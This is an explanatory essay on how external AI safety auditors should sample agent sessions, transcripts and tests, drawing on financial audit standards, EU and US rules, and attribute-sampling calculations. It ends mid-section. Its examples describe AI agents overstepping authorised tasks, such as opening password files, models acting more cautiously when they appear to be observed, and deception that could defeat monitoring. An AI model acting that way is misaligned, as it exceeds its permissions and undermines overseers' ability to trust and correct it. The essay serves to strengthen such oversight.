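# How third-party AI safety auditors should sample transcripts and behaviours as evidence

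## What AI safety auditors examine, and why they must sample

In a third-party AI safety audit, an outside organisation with no stake in the result examines an AI system, and often the company that built it. The auditor checks whether the company's statements about safety are true, and whether its systems and practices meet a standard, such as a law, an industry norm or the company's own published policy. The definition in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also requires an audit of a "frontier" developer to rest on deep, secure access to non-public information. A developer counts as frontier if its general-purpose systems are at most a year behind the state of the art. The paper uses "assessment" for the wider set of activities that measure a system or check a claim about it. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that frontier AI auditing, as they strictly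 defined it, did not yet exist, though a growing field of outside assessment did.

Companies also test their own systems, which they know far better than any external auditor does. But the company that decides whether a model is safe enough to release is also competing to release it quickly, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early. External auditors avoid some of that pressure, but they rarely have more than a few weeks to assess a system, and sometimes only days.

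*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the AI developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes confirmation, where the assessor re-runs or reviews the company's tests, from robustness work, where the assessor uses different methods to check whether the company's conclusion still holds. Assessors seldom re-run everything. More commonly, according to the Forum, they pick the results that look surprising, matter most for safety, or sit close to a decision threshold. The audit's conclusion therefore depends on which evidence they choose to examine.

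### Three sources of evidence about behaviour

Auditors study the system, read policies and interview staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that access to people matters most. But to judge how a system behaves, auditors have to examine its behaviour, which they can find in three places.

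- Logs of real use record what the system did for actual users. They show it under natural conditions, but they contain only situations that have already come up.
- Transcripts of tests record earlier trials, usually the company's own. A transcript is the full record of one run or conversation: instructions, outputs, calls to tools such as a browser, and the model's written reasoning where the company makes it available. Tests can cover situations that are rare in ordinary use, but the company picked the situations.
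- New tests let the auditor pick. Their weakness is that the system may respond to being tested.

There is some evidence for that last worry. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, reported an experiment that kept the tasks the same but varied the apparent identity of the user. The effects were small on average, Krywko reports, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI lab employee. Chiodo recommends sampling a model's behaviour when it does not think it is being watched, which in practice favours using logs. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, is not convinced by random sampling of interactions, because it does not let anyone anticipate new problems. The two seem to have different questions in mind, since logs can be used to measure how often something happens now but do not contain failures that have yet to happen.

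### One question and a million sessions

Suppose a company sells an AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out work in many steps. An auditor has to say whether the agent stays within its authorised tasks. The company has logs of one million sessions from the past three months.

The *population* is the complete set of items the auditor wants to draw a conclusion about, which here is every session the agent ran in those three months. The *sampling frame* is the list or store the auditor draws from, in this case the company's log store. The two are easy to confuse, but the store might lack sessions from customers whose contracts forbid the company to keep records, or from a version that only the company's own staff use. Brundage and colleagues call a related mistake "portfolio blindness". Developers run preview builds, customised models and internal tools with wider permissions than the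 public product, so an audit can correctly clear the flagship product but miss a riskier internal one, about which even a million sessions from the public product would provide very little information.

The *sampling unit* is the item that the auditor draws and judges. A session is the natural unit here, though the auditor could also use a message, a task or a user account. A *deviation* is an item that fails the criterion, such as a session in which the agent opens a password file when its task gives it no reason to. The *grader* is the person or model that reads each item and decides whether it meets the criterion.

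Suppose that 1,000 of the million sessions are deviations, or one in a thousand. An auditor who draws 100 sessions at random has about a 90 per cent chance of finding none. The auditor will therefore probably get a clean result whether the agent is flawless or oversteps a thousand times a quarter. This is *sampling risk*, the risk that the sample leads to a different conclusion than examining every item in the same way would. Larger samples reduce it. With 3,000 sessions, the chance of seeing no deviation falls to about 5 per cent. Financial auditors have a formula for calculating how many items they need from the risk they will accept.

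*Nonsampling risk* is the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion for any reason other than sampling, and drawing more items does not reduce it. The log may omit some tool calls, the written rule may be too vague to apply, or the grader may read a deviation and not recognise it. If the grader catches only half of the deviations, an auditor who has all one million sessions graded will report 500 deviations instead of 1,000, even though there is no sampling error.

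All these calculations assume that the auditor picks sessions at random. An auditor can instead choose sessions that look suspicious, such as those in which the agent accessed credentials. This *targeted selection* will usually find more deviations per hour of reading. It does not by itself give the rate of deviations across all sessions, because the auditor does not know how the suspicious sessions compare with the rest.

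### Why reading everything does not solve it

One person reviewing a million sessions at five minutes each would need more than 83,000 hours, or about 46 working years. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a basic audit costs $300,000 to $600,000. Even if auditors spent that whole budget on reviewing the sessions, they would have at most 60 cents for each one.

A language model can read the whole store, and auditors will surely use one, but they will still have to sample the sessions it clears. Suppose the model flags 2,000 sessions, and human reviewers read them all and confirm 600 deviations. The scan improves on a random sample of 300 sessions, which would more likely than not have contained no deviation. But the model also cleared 998,000 sessions, and nobody yet knows how many of those verdicts are wrong. If one in a thousand is wrong, the store holds another 998 deviations,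 more than the reviewers found. To estimate the error rate, somebody has to draw a sample of the cleared sessions and judge them independently of the scan.

The number of possible new tests is unlimited. The auditor can reword an instruction, add a tool, lengthen the task or change the user's apparent identity, and each change makes another test. The Frontier Model Forum notes, in connection with re-running company evaluations, that models can be surprisingly sensitive to small changes in a prompt and that their outputs unavoidably vary from run to run, so even the same test can end differently the second time. If an agent oversteps twice in 400 tests, the auditor can generalise beyond those tests only if they can describe the range of situations the tests came from and how the tests were chosen.

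### Where auditing stands in December 2026

Auditors will soon face these questions in practice. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments released on 29 September 2026. The accord had no dates, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists those that followed in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and aim for a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The pledges are voluntary, and they set no date by which the auditors must finish.

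The accord also doesn't specify what the auditors have to do. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor or what independence requires, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would presumably gain from stricter entry rules, but Krywko had similarly reported in September that no standard exists for what a rigorous AI audit involves.

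Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), the most developed attempt to grade the rigour of audits. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust and so can rule out more ways of being wrong. The costs are rough guesses by Brundage and colleagues.

| Level | Length and cost | Typical access | What the auditor still cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of the model, its written reasoning, some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
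| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; about $1 million or more | Partial view of the model's internals, samples of training and testing logs, staff interviews | Problems in unsampled systems or processes; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; possibly several million dollars a year | Full access to models, detailed logs with cryptographic proof of origin, continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
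| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; possibly several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure, several independent audit teams, unannounced inspections | Evasion techniques that nobody has yet thought of |

Brundage and colleagues want all frontier AI to be audited at AAL-1 or above, and think the most advanced developers should aim to reach AAL-2 soon. They say the evaluation organisation METR did one of the first AAL-1 audits when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

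The assurance levels include almost no guidance on how to design a sample. At AAL-2, the auditor receives samples of logs and reproduces a sample of the company's evaluations, and the authors state that such auditors "assume sampled areas are representative". The authors list random sampling of logs as one of several safeguards against selective disclosure, but only for the highest levels of assurance. Elsewhere they ask that tests cover a representative range of real-world inputs and that auditors decide in advance what counts as sufficient evidence, though they concede that the field has no accepted criteria that detailed. They don't give a sample size, a tolerable deviation rate, a scheme for dividing the items into groups, or a rule about who selects them. Financial auditing standards, by contrast, give considerable guidance on sampling.

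AAL-2 depends heavily on the assumption that the information the company provides is representative. In the example of a million sessions, if the company chooses which 2,000 to provide, the auditor can read every one carefully and still have no sound basis for a statement about the other 998,000. If the auditor draws the 2,000 at random from a complete index, there is no need to assume that they are representative, and sampling risk measures how far off they might be. This requires only an index, a random number generator and the company's agreement to open whichever sessions are selected. It is odd to reserve random sampling for levels that may take years of investment to reach. A random draw would not expose sessions that the company had left out of the index, and the more extensive measures of AAL-3 and AAL-4 do seem necessary for that. The paper describes its levels as preliminary sketches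 and calls for further policy analysis to specify them more rigorously.

Academic work does not fill the gap either, at least in the one area that has been surveyed recently. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 documents, selected from 4,259, on "system integration audits", which examine how the parts of an AI system work with each other and with their surroundings instead of testing the model alone. Of the 58, 65.5 per cent proposed or conceptualised an audit approach rather than applying an existing one. The documents contained more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 qualities, and fewer than 5 per cent cited an established standard or certification, so the criteria varied widely between audits. Most of the audits also lacked an external, independent auditor.

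The review is a limited guide to current practice. Its database searches date from November 2024 and covered mainly academic literature, so they would have missed much of what specialist evaluation organisations do. Under 30 per cent of the documents dealt with general-purpose, generative or multimodal systems. Davis and colleagues also found that many documents reported measures of a model, such as its accuracy, as if they described the performance of the whole system. In sampling terms, this is an error about the population, because the auditors examined one set of items and drew their conclusion about a larger one.

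## What auditing standards and laws say about samples

Auditors of American public companies sample under *AS 2315*, a standard that dates from 1983. It is now a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that Congress established to oversee those audits. The standard covers two kinds of test. In a test of details, the auditor checks amounts of money, for example whether customers owe what the accounts show. In a test of controls, the auditor checks whether staff followed a set procedure, such as getting a manager's approval for each payment. Checking whether an AI agent stayed within its authorised tasks is more like a test of controls, since each session either complies or doesn't.

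The international counterpart to AS 2315 is ISA 530, which many countries adopt with small changes. The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), publishes the British edition, *ISA (UK) 530* (2025). ISA (UK) 530 agrees with AS 2315 on most points but is stricter on a few that matter for AI.

### Statistical sampling is optional

AS 2315 allows both statistical and nonstatistical sampling, and accepts that either can provide enough evidence if the auditor applies it properly. Under ISA 530, sampling is statistical only if the auditor selects the items at random and uses probability theory to evaluate the results, including the sampling risk. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530* (2022) defines it the same way. Sample size is not part of the definition, so an auditor who hand-picks 5,000 transcripts has not taken a statistical sample.

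ISO 19011, the International Organization for Standardization's guidance on auditing management systems, similarly distinguishes judgement-based from statistical sampling. Management-system audits check whether an organisation has suitable procedures and follows them, which is also much of what an AI governance audit does.

Leaving the choice to auditors creates a loophole, because an auditor who finds the statistical sample too expensive could take a smaller one and call it judgement. The PCAOB has partly closed it. For financial years that began before 15 December 2010, the PCAOB required auditors to consider three factors (the tolerable deviation rate, the likely rate and the acceptable risk) and then use professional judgement to set the size. In the current text, the PCAOB still lets auditors do without the formula, but adds that a properly applied nonstatistical sample will ordinarily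 be at least as large as an efficient statistical one.

The main argument for the nonstatistical approach is cost. The PCAOB mentions that statistical sampling adds the expense of training auditors, designing samples and selecting the items. Selection was presumably a burden when the items were paper invoices in filing cabinets, but it is much easier when a company already keeps its transcripts in a database.

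Whichever approach auditors take, every item in the population should have a chance of being selected, and ideally the method can select items from the entire period under audit. A folder of transcripts chosen by the AI company does not meet this requirement, because the auditor cannot select the transcripts left out of it. Auditors can use random selection to meet it. ISA 530 also accepts systematic selection (every hundredth item, say) and haphazard selection, in which the auditor picks items without a formal technique while trying to avoid bias.

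The standards also require auditors to consider what the population leaves out. The PCAOB's example is an account that understates what a company owes. Sampling the recorded debts can't reveal an unrecorded one, so the auditor might sample later payments instead and check whether each matches a recorded debt. Under ISA 530, any auditor who samples must also gather evidence that the population is complete. For an AI agent, the auditor could start from billing records or the logs of the tools the agent called, and check that each entry matches a stored session.

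AS 2315 applies when an auditor examines some items in order to draw a conclusion about the whole population. It does not cover an auditor who examines a few transactions only to understand how the business works. Much early reading of transcripts has a similar purpose, so it would be unreasonable to require a random sample for it.

### The 5 and 10 per cent rates

In AS 2315, the tolerable rate is the highest rate of deviations the auditor will accept without changing the planned level of reliance on the control. For example, the PCAOB says a rate of 5 per cent "or possibly less" would be reasonable if the auditor plans to rely heavily on the control and wants most of the assurance to come from this one sample. If the auditor plans to rely on the control less, or will also interview staff and watch them at work, 10 per cent or more may be reasonable.

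Those rates look very loose for AI safety. In the example of a million agent sessions, an auditor with a tolerable rate of 5 per cent could accept almost 50,000 sessions in which the agent overstepped. Accountants can accept such rates because a deviation is usually not itself the harm. A payment without a manager's signature may still be proper, and the accounts are wrong only if the same transaction also has a wrong amount. The PCAOB therefore expects misstatements to be rarer than deviations.

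Some AI controls are like signature requirements. If a company promises that a person will review every session its monitor flags, and reviewers skip 3 per cent of them, most of the skipped sessions will probably turn out to be harmless. But an agent that opens a password file without a reason has already done what the auditor is worried about. There is no reason to think the rate of lapses tolerated for missing signatures suits that case.

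Financial auditors also rarely depend on one sample. An appendix to AS 2315 sets out the relationship for tests of details as a formula:

TD = AR / (IR × CR × AP)

AR is the overall risk the auditor will accept of missing a material error. IR is the risk that such an error arises, CR the risk that the company's own controls miss it, and AP the risk that the auditor's other procedures miss it. TD is the risk the auditor can accept that the sample misses it. Suppose the auditor accepts an overall risk of 5 per cent and sets IR at 100 per cent (the worst case), CR at 50 per cent and AP at 30 per cent. Then TD is 0.05 / (1 × 0.5 × 0.3), or about 33 per cent, and a fairly small sample is enough. If the auditor can't rely on controls or other procedures, CR and AP are both 100 per cent, so TD falls to 5 per cent and the sample has to be larger.

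The PCAOB presents the formula as a planning aid, not a complete model. Multiplying the terms assumes that the separate checks fail independently. This assumption would be risky for an AI company that uses one model to monitor a closely related one, because both may miss the same things.

AS 2315 also contains one worked example for tests of controls. With a tolerable rate of 5 per cent and a sample of 60 items, the auditor may conclude that the sampling risk is acceptably low if there are no deviations, and unacceptably high if there are two or more. The example doesn't cover exactly one deviation. If the true rate were 5 per cent, a sample of 60 would contain at most one deviation about 19 per cent of the time. That is above the 5 to 10 per cent risk that a footnote suggests for auditors who quantify it, so one deviation should probably be enough to fail.

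The PCAOB cautions that risk levels from other fields aren't necessarily right for financial auditing, because an audit combines many related tests and sources of evidence. The same caution applies to using accountants' figures in AI audits.

### Items outside the sample, and items that go missing

In tests of details, the auditor should examine every item for which accepting some sampling risk isn't justified, such as a single balance large enough to exceed the tolerable error by itself. The auditor then excludes those items from the population to be sampled. An AI safety auditor could treat sessions in which an agent had administrator access to the company's servers the same way. If there are 400 of them among the million, it makes sense to read all 400 and sample from the other 999,600.

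Sometimes the auditor can't examine an item in the sample, perhaps because the paperwork is lost. Under AS 2315, the auditor should consider the reasons and ordinarily count the item as a deviation. ISA 530 is stricter and requires the auditor to treat the item as a deviation if neither the planned procedure nor a suitable alternative is possible. The auditor may substitute another item only when the procedure doesn't apply to the first one, as when a sample for testing payment approvals includes a cheque that the company had properly cancelled.

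Treating items the auditor can't examine as deviations may be the most useful rule in either standard for AI audits. Suppose an auditor draws 300 sessions and the company can't open 12 of them, because of customer contracts or because the tool calls are missing from the log. Counting the 12 as deviations gives the company a reason to find the records or agree on another way to check them, whereas quietly replacing them would let it withhold its worst sessions without consequence. The rule is harsh on a company with a privacy obligation, which would do better to exclude such sessions openly from the population before the draw and accept a conclusion that doesn't cover them.

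### Why a deviation happened

Under AS 2315, auditors have to consider the number of deviations and the nature and cause of each, including whether it came from carelessness, a misunderstood instruction or something deliberate. A deliberate breach ordinarily calls for a broader look at the rest of the audit than a mistake does, so two samples with three deviations each can lead to different conclusions.

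Under ISA 530, if the deviations found in a sample share a feature, such as a location or a period, the auditor may identify all the items in the population with that feature and extend the testing to them. For an AI agent, the shared feature might be a particular tool or a software update. The auditor would in effect use the random sample to decide where to target further testing.

The standard also limits when an auditor can dismiss a deviation as an "anomaly", meaning one that demonstrably doesn't represent the population. Auditors should do this only in "extremely rare circumstances", and they must do extra work to become highly certain that the problem doesn't affect the remaining items. A developer shown a bad transcript may well reply that it was a one-off, caused by an odd prompt or a bug that engineers have since fixed. Under ISA 530, that explanation wouldn't be enough without evidence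 about the other transcripts.

An amendment to AS 2315's paragraph on nonsampling risk (.11) takes effect on 15 December 2026. QC 1000, a new standard on audit firms' quality control, takes effect the same day, after the PCAOB (2025) postponed it by a year. The existing paragraph refers readers to an older quality-control standard, so the amendment probably updates that reference. The paragraphs on choosing and evaluating samples stay the same.

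The existing paragraph .11 also states that good planning, supervision and conduct can reduce nonsampling risk to a negligible level. AI auditors shouldn't rely on this claim. It is usually clear whether an invoice was approved, but it can be hard to judge whether an agent had a good reason to open a file, and the grader may be another language model with its own blind spots.

### Audits of online platforms in the EU

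The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires independent audits of online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed rules. Its Article 12, on sampling, is probably the closest existing law to a sampling rule for AI audits, because DSA auditors also have to judge algorithmic systems from a small part of their activity.

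Auditors must choose the sample size and sampling method "without interference by the audited provider", and must aim to minimise detection risk, the risk of missing a relevant error or omission in the information the platform provides. The sample must be representative. Where appropriate, auditors must take account of the whole audited period, changes to the service and its context during that time, features of the algorithms such as personalisation, other relevant divisions in the data, and concerns about particular groups such as minors. The audit report must justify the sample size and method.

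Attention to change over time would matter a good deal for AI. If a company replaced the model behind its agent twice in three months, a sample from the last two weeks would cover only the newest version.

Article 10 adds a safeguard against picking the method after seeing the results. The report must describe the criteria and tests that the auditor designed before starting, along with any later changes. It must also state, in words or numbers, a materiality threshold, the point beyond which deviations or misstatements would affect the conclusion. "No systematic failure to remove illegal content" would presumably qualify as a threshold in words, though two auditors could easily disagree about when failures become systematic.

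The regulation sets no minimum sample size and leaves the auditor to decide how many items to examine. The audit as a whole has to provide only a "reasonable" level of assurance, which the Commission defines as high but not absolute. The auditor therefore doesn't have to examine everything, even though minimising detection risk, read literally, would require it.

Auditors also have to decide which population a sample should represent. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger et al., 2025) distinguishes samples taken before a platform moderates content from samples taken afterwards. The first kind shows what people try to post, while the second shows what users see but leaves out everything the platform has removed. If a company filters its model's answers, someone auditing an AI model must likewise choose whether to sample answers from before or after the filter, since these are different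 populations.

Sekwenz and colleagues argue for designing samples around each risk and having reviewers assess them against the law. They reject any single method for all DSA audits, which is reasonable because the law covers both illegal goods and election interference. An auditor therefore needs more than the word "representative" to decide which items to draw.

### Five random samples under the EU's AI code

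The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code of practice, sets a more specific rule for the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Companies that sign it must send a report on each such model to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, before placing the model on the market. Under Measure 7.3, point (1)(f), the report must include "at least five, random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant model evaluation".

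The measure requires the company to supply a small random sample, which can consist of single answers or full records of an agent's run. The company must also supply any runs that materially affect the understanding of a risk. If the AI Office later asks for more, the company must provide a "sufficiently large number" of random samples.

Five transcripts can't establish a rate of misbehaviour. If the model misbehaved in 20% of runs, a random sample of five would contain no misbehaviour about a third of the time. But the stated purpose is to help others interpret the evaluation results, and five transcripts may be quite useful for that. A reader can see what the task looked like, whether the model ran into a broken tool, and whether the score matches what happened.

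The measure's weakness is that the company draws the samples and has the first say on which evaluations are relevant. The company doesn't have to show how it drew the samples, so it could generate several sets of five and send the most flattering one, and the AI Office would have trouble noticing. The DSA regulation, by contrast, keeps the platform out of the selection but sets no minimum number of samples.

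The code's glossary mentions "large enough sample sizes" and statistical power among the ways to show that an evaluation is sound, but gives no figure for either. The code also requires signatories to involve independent external evaluators in most cases. Its one figure here is for time rather than evidence, and it describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

The code is voluntary, though the Commission and the AI Board have accepted it as an adequate way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among its signatories. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta isn't on the list.

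### State laws in the US

Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues reported in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 and covers frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year. The Act's penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

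Public descriptions of the Act include no sampling rule. The summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists requirements for auditors' access and for reporting, retaining and publishing the results, but none for how auditors choose their evidence. A summary that short could omit a relevant clause, but a minimum sample or required method would be unusual in a law of this kind, so someone would probably have remarked on it.

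The audit tests whether the developer complies with the Act, much of which concerns publishing a safety framework, assessing catastrophic risks and reporting incidents. An auditor might be able to check much of this from documents and interviews. Whether the auditor must read any transcripts probably depends on what the developer promises in its framework about its models' behaviour.

Legislators and industry argued about how much the bill left open. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that the Senate Republican leader, John Curran, complained that he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Amendments then clarified who may do the audits and what the audits should include. Ninia Linero of the industry group TechNet still objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". A sampling rule would answer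 only part of this objection, because it could set how many transcripts an auditor reads and who picks them, but the auditor would still have to judge whether a particular transcript shows unsafe behaviour.

California is starting by regulating AI auditors, and CIO Dive reported in September 2026 that Governor Newsom had signed two bills to do so. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency is to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for verification organisations, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. In the mid-2026 version that CalMatters summarised, unregistered auditors may not conduct covered audits from 1 January 2029.

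The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* describes an earlier version of the bill that would have required auditors to follow "generally accepted industry best practices". That would have given auditors almost no guidance on sampling, since the field has no generally accepted sampling practice. The SB 813 working groups seem a more promising place for a sampling rule. In Virginia, a legislative commission is still studying whether the state should license AI auditors.

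### What the rules leave to the auditor

The EU code's five samples, a minimum for disclosure, are the only firm minimum in any of these standards and codes. The 5 and 10 per cent rates in AS 2315 and the sample of 60 are examples of what an auditor "might" decide. ISA 530 requires a sample large enough to reduce sampling risk to an acceptably low level, but leaves both that level and the tolerable rate to the auditor. The standards mostly list factors the auditor has to consider, and the DSA regulation also requires the auditor to give reasons in the report.

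Discretion is less dangerous in financial auditing than it would be in AI. Financial auditors first estimate materiality, the smallest error that would mislead someone relying on the accounts, and use it to decide how much error they can tolerate in a sample. They can often estimate the expected deviation rate from earlier audits, and ISA 530 also lets them estimate it by examining a few items first. In the US, a regulator oversees their work. An AI auditor has no agreed estimate of how many unauthorised actions are too many, and for a new model may have little idea how many to expect.

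A written justification helps readers see what the auditor did, but it doesn't make the sample adequate. Suppose one auditor of the million-session agent reads 60 random sessions and cites the example in AS 2315, while another reads 3,000 because even rare breaches could be serious. Both have justified their choice, but if one session in a thousand contains a breach, the first auditor has about a 6 per cent chance of finding one and the second has about a 95 per cent chance.

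## How attribute sampling sets a sample size

Accountants have disagreed about sample sizes too. In 1955 the body that became the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) published several accountants' plans for one practice case and found no clear pattern in how much they would sample. AICPA's *Audit sampling* (1983) recounts the episode and includes tables for tests of controls, which give a sample size based on three choices the auditor makes.

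The auditor sets a tolerable deviation rate, estimates an expected deviation rate, and chooses a *risk of overreliance*, the chance of accepting a population whose true deviation rate is above the tolerable one. A 5 per cent risk of overreliance is the same as 95 per cent confidence. Statisticians call the method *attribute sampling* because each item either has a stated property (here, being a deviation) or lacks it. The sample-size tables come from the binomial distribution, and anyone can rebuild them in a spreadsheet.

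### When one deviation is enough to fail

Suppose the agent oversteps in a share p of its sessions. A random session is then clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent random sessions are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. If the auditor passes the agent only when every sampled session is clean, the danger is that p is above the tolerable rate T and the sample comes out clean anyway. This is most likely when p is barely above T. The auditor therefore only has to make sure that the chance at T itself is no more than the accepted risk R:

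(1 − T)^n ≤ R

Taking logarithms gives the sample size:

n = ln(R) / ln(1 − T), rounded up

With a tolerable rate of 5 per cent and a risk of 5 per cent, n is −2.996 / −0.0513, or 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 sessions. That is presumably why the example in AS 2315 uses 60. At the same risk, the auditor needs 29 sessions for a tolerable rate of 10 per cent, 299 for 1 per cent and 2,995 for 0.1 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, the sample size is roughly 3 divided by the tolerable rate.

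Lowering the tolerable rate therefore increases the sample size much more than lowering the risk does. Cutting the tolerable rate from 1 to 0.1 per cent multiplies the sample by ten, while cutting the risk from 5 to 1 per cent, with the tolerable rate still at 1 per cent, raises it from 299 to 459.

The 5 per cent means that an auditor who used this procedure on many agents that overstep in exactly 1 per cent of sessions would pass about one in twenty of them. The probability that this particular agent is over the limit is different, because it also depends on how likely that was before the test.

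Some American rules use the zero-deviation version. A fuels regulation reproduced by J. J. Keller prescribes a sample of 29 items for any population of 66 or more, based on 95 per cent confidence, a 10 per cent tolerable rate and no expected errors. The inspector general of the US housing department (HUD OIG, 2011) accepts a tolerable rate of 5 to 10 per cent but expects no exceptions, so a single exception indicates noncompliance.

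Auditors who test several rules at once need larger samples, because each test is another chance to pass something wrongly. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) divides the total risk among the tests. If the total risk is 5 per cent and there are ten tests, each test gets 0.5 per cent, and the sample needed for a 1 per cent tolerable rate rises from 299 sessions to 528. An auditor checking ten rules for one agent can use the same 528 sessions for all of them.

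### The cost of failing a good agent

If the auditor requires a sample with no deviations, agents that are good but not perfect can often fail. Suppose the tolerable rate is 1 per cent and the agent oversteps in 0.2 per cent of its sessions, a fifth of that rate. The auditor will still fail the agent about 45 per cent of the time, because a sample of 299 sessions will contain at least one deviation that often.

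The AICPA calls the chance of this opposite error the risk of underreliance, and the PCAOB treats it as a matter of efficiency. An accountant who wrongly distrusts a control does more checking elsewhere and ordinarily still reaches the right conclusion. AI auditors may not have other procedures to fall back on. If a company can't release a model until it passes, wrongly failing it could delay the release, and engineers could waste time on a problem that is already within the agreed limit.

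The auditor can reduce this risk by taking a larger sample and allowing a few deviations in it. If k is the number allowed, the chance of passing at the tolerable rate is the sum of the chances of finding 0, 1, 2 and so on up to k deviations:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) × T^i × (1 − T)^(n − i) ≤ R

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of n. For one allowed deviation and a tolerable rate of 5 per cent, a sample of 93 has a probability of 0.0085 of no deviations and 0.0415 of exactly one, a total just under 0.05. The smallest sample that works is 93, because the total for 92 is 0.052.

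The same calculation gives these sizes at a 5 per cent risk of overreliance:

| Deviations allowed | 10% tolerable | 5% tolerable | 1% tolerable | 0.1% tolerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 | 6,294 |
| 3 | 76 | 153 | 773 | 7,752 |

All the plans in a column offer the same protection against a bad agent, but they treat a good one very differently. For a tolerable rate of 1 per cent and an agent that really oversteps in 0.2 per cent of sessions, at five minutes of reading per session:

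| Sessions | Deviations allowed | Chance of failing the agent | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 45% | 25 hours |
| 473 | 1 | 24% | 39 hours |
| 628 | 2 | 13% | 52 hours |
| 773 | 3 | 7% | 64 hours |

About 40 extra hours of reading cut the chance of a wrong failure from 45 to 7 per cent. That seems worthwhile when a failure could delay a product, though an auditor with only a few days on site might not have the time.

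### Reading the AICPA tables

The AICPA prints one table of sample sizes for a 5 per cent risk of overreliance and another for 10 per cent. The columns are tolerable deviation rates from 2 to 20 per cent, and the rows are expected deviation rates from 0 to 7 per cent. The sample size is in the cell where the auditor's two rates meet. At a 5 per cent risk, with a tolerable rate of 5 per cent and an expected rate of 1 per cent, the entry is "93(1)", which means 93 items with one deviation allowed. If the auditor finds no more than one deviation, the sample supports relying on the control.

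The expected rate determines how many deviations the plan must allow. An auditor can rebuild a cell by multiplying the sample size for zero deviations by the expected rate, then repeating this with the size for one more deviation until the result is no more than the number allowed. With an expected rate of 2 per cent and a tolerable rate of 5 per cent, 59 items would contain 1.18 deviations on average, which is more than zero. The next sizes, 93, 124 and 153, would contain 1.86, 2.48 and 3.06, which are more than the one, two and three allowed. At 181 items the average is 3.62 and the plan allows four, so the cell reads "181(4)".

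The required sample size rises steeply as the expected rate approaches the tolerable rate. If the tolerable rate is 5 per cent and the expected rate is 3 per cent, an auditor needs 361 items. AICPA includes that figure only as an illustration and doesn't suggest that so large a sample would be worth the cost. Accountants who expect a rate above the tolerable one generally skip the test and don't rely on the control. The equivalent for an AI agent would be to send it back for repair before any sampling.

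The lowest tolerable rate in the tables is 2 per cent, which is low enough for accountants' purposes. The AICPA's illustrative rates are 2 to 7 per cent for substantial reliance on a control, 6 to 12 per cent for moderate reliance and 11 to 20 per cent for little reliance. AI auditors who want a tolerable rate of 1 per cent or less will have to use the formula.

AICPA's *Audit sampling* (1992) repeats the same sample sizes, but any figure that matters is worth recalculating. jfa's *test aicpa appendix a* (2023), a test file for auditing software, compares the 2017 edition with a binomial calculation. For a risk of 10 per cent, a tolerable rate of 5 per cent and an expected rate of 3.5 per cent, the software gives 423 items where the printed table has 200. The printed figure can't be right, because 3.5 per cent of 200 is seven deviations, and a sample of 200 with seven deviations can't rule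 out a true rate of 5.9 per cent, which is above the tolerable rate.

### The upper deviation limit

That 5.9 per cent is an *upper deviation limit*, the highest deviation rate still consistent with the sample at the stated confidence. To find it, the auditor reverses the calculation, taking the sample size n and the number of deviations k as known and solving for the rate at which the sample would contain k or fewer deviations with probability R. If there are no deviations, the limit is 1 − R^(1/n). Otherwise, a spreadsheet can find it with the inverse of the beta distribution, for example BETA.INV(1 − R, k + 1, n − k).

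McGraw Hill's *EXHIBIT EB.1 Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance* reproduces AICPA's limits for samples of up to 500. Some of them, in per cent:

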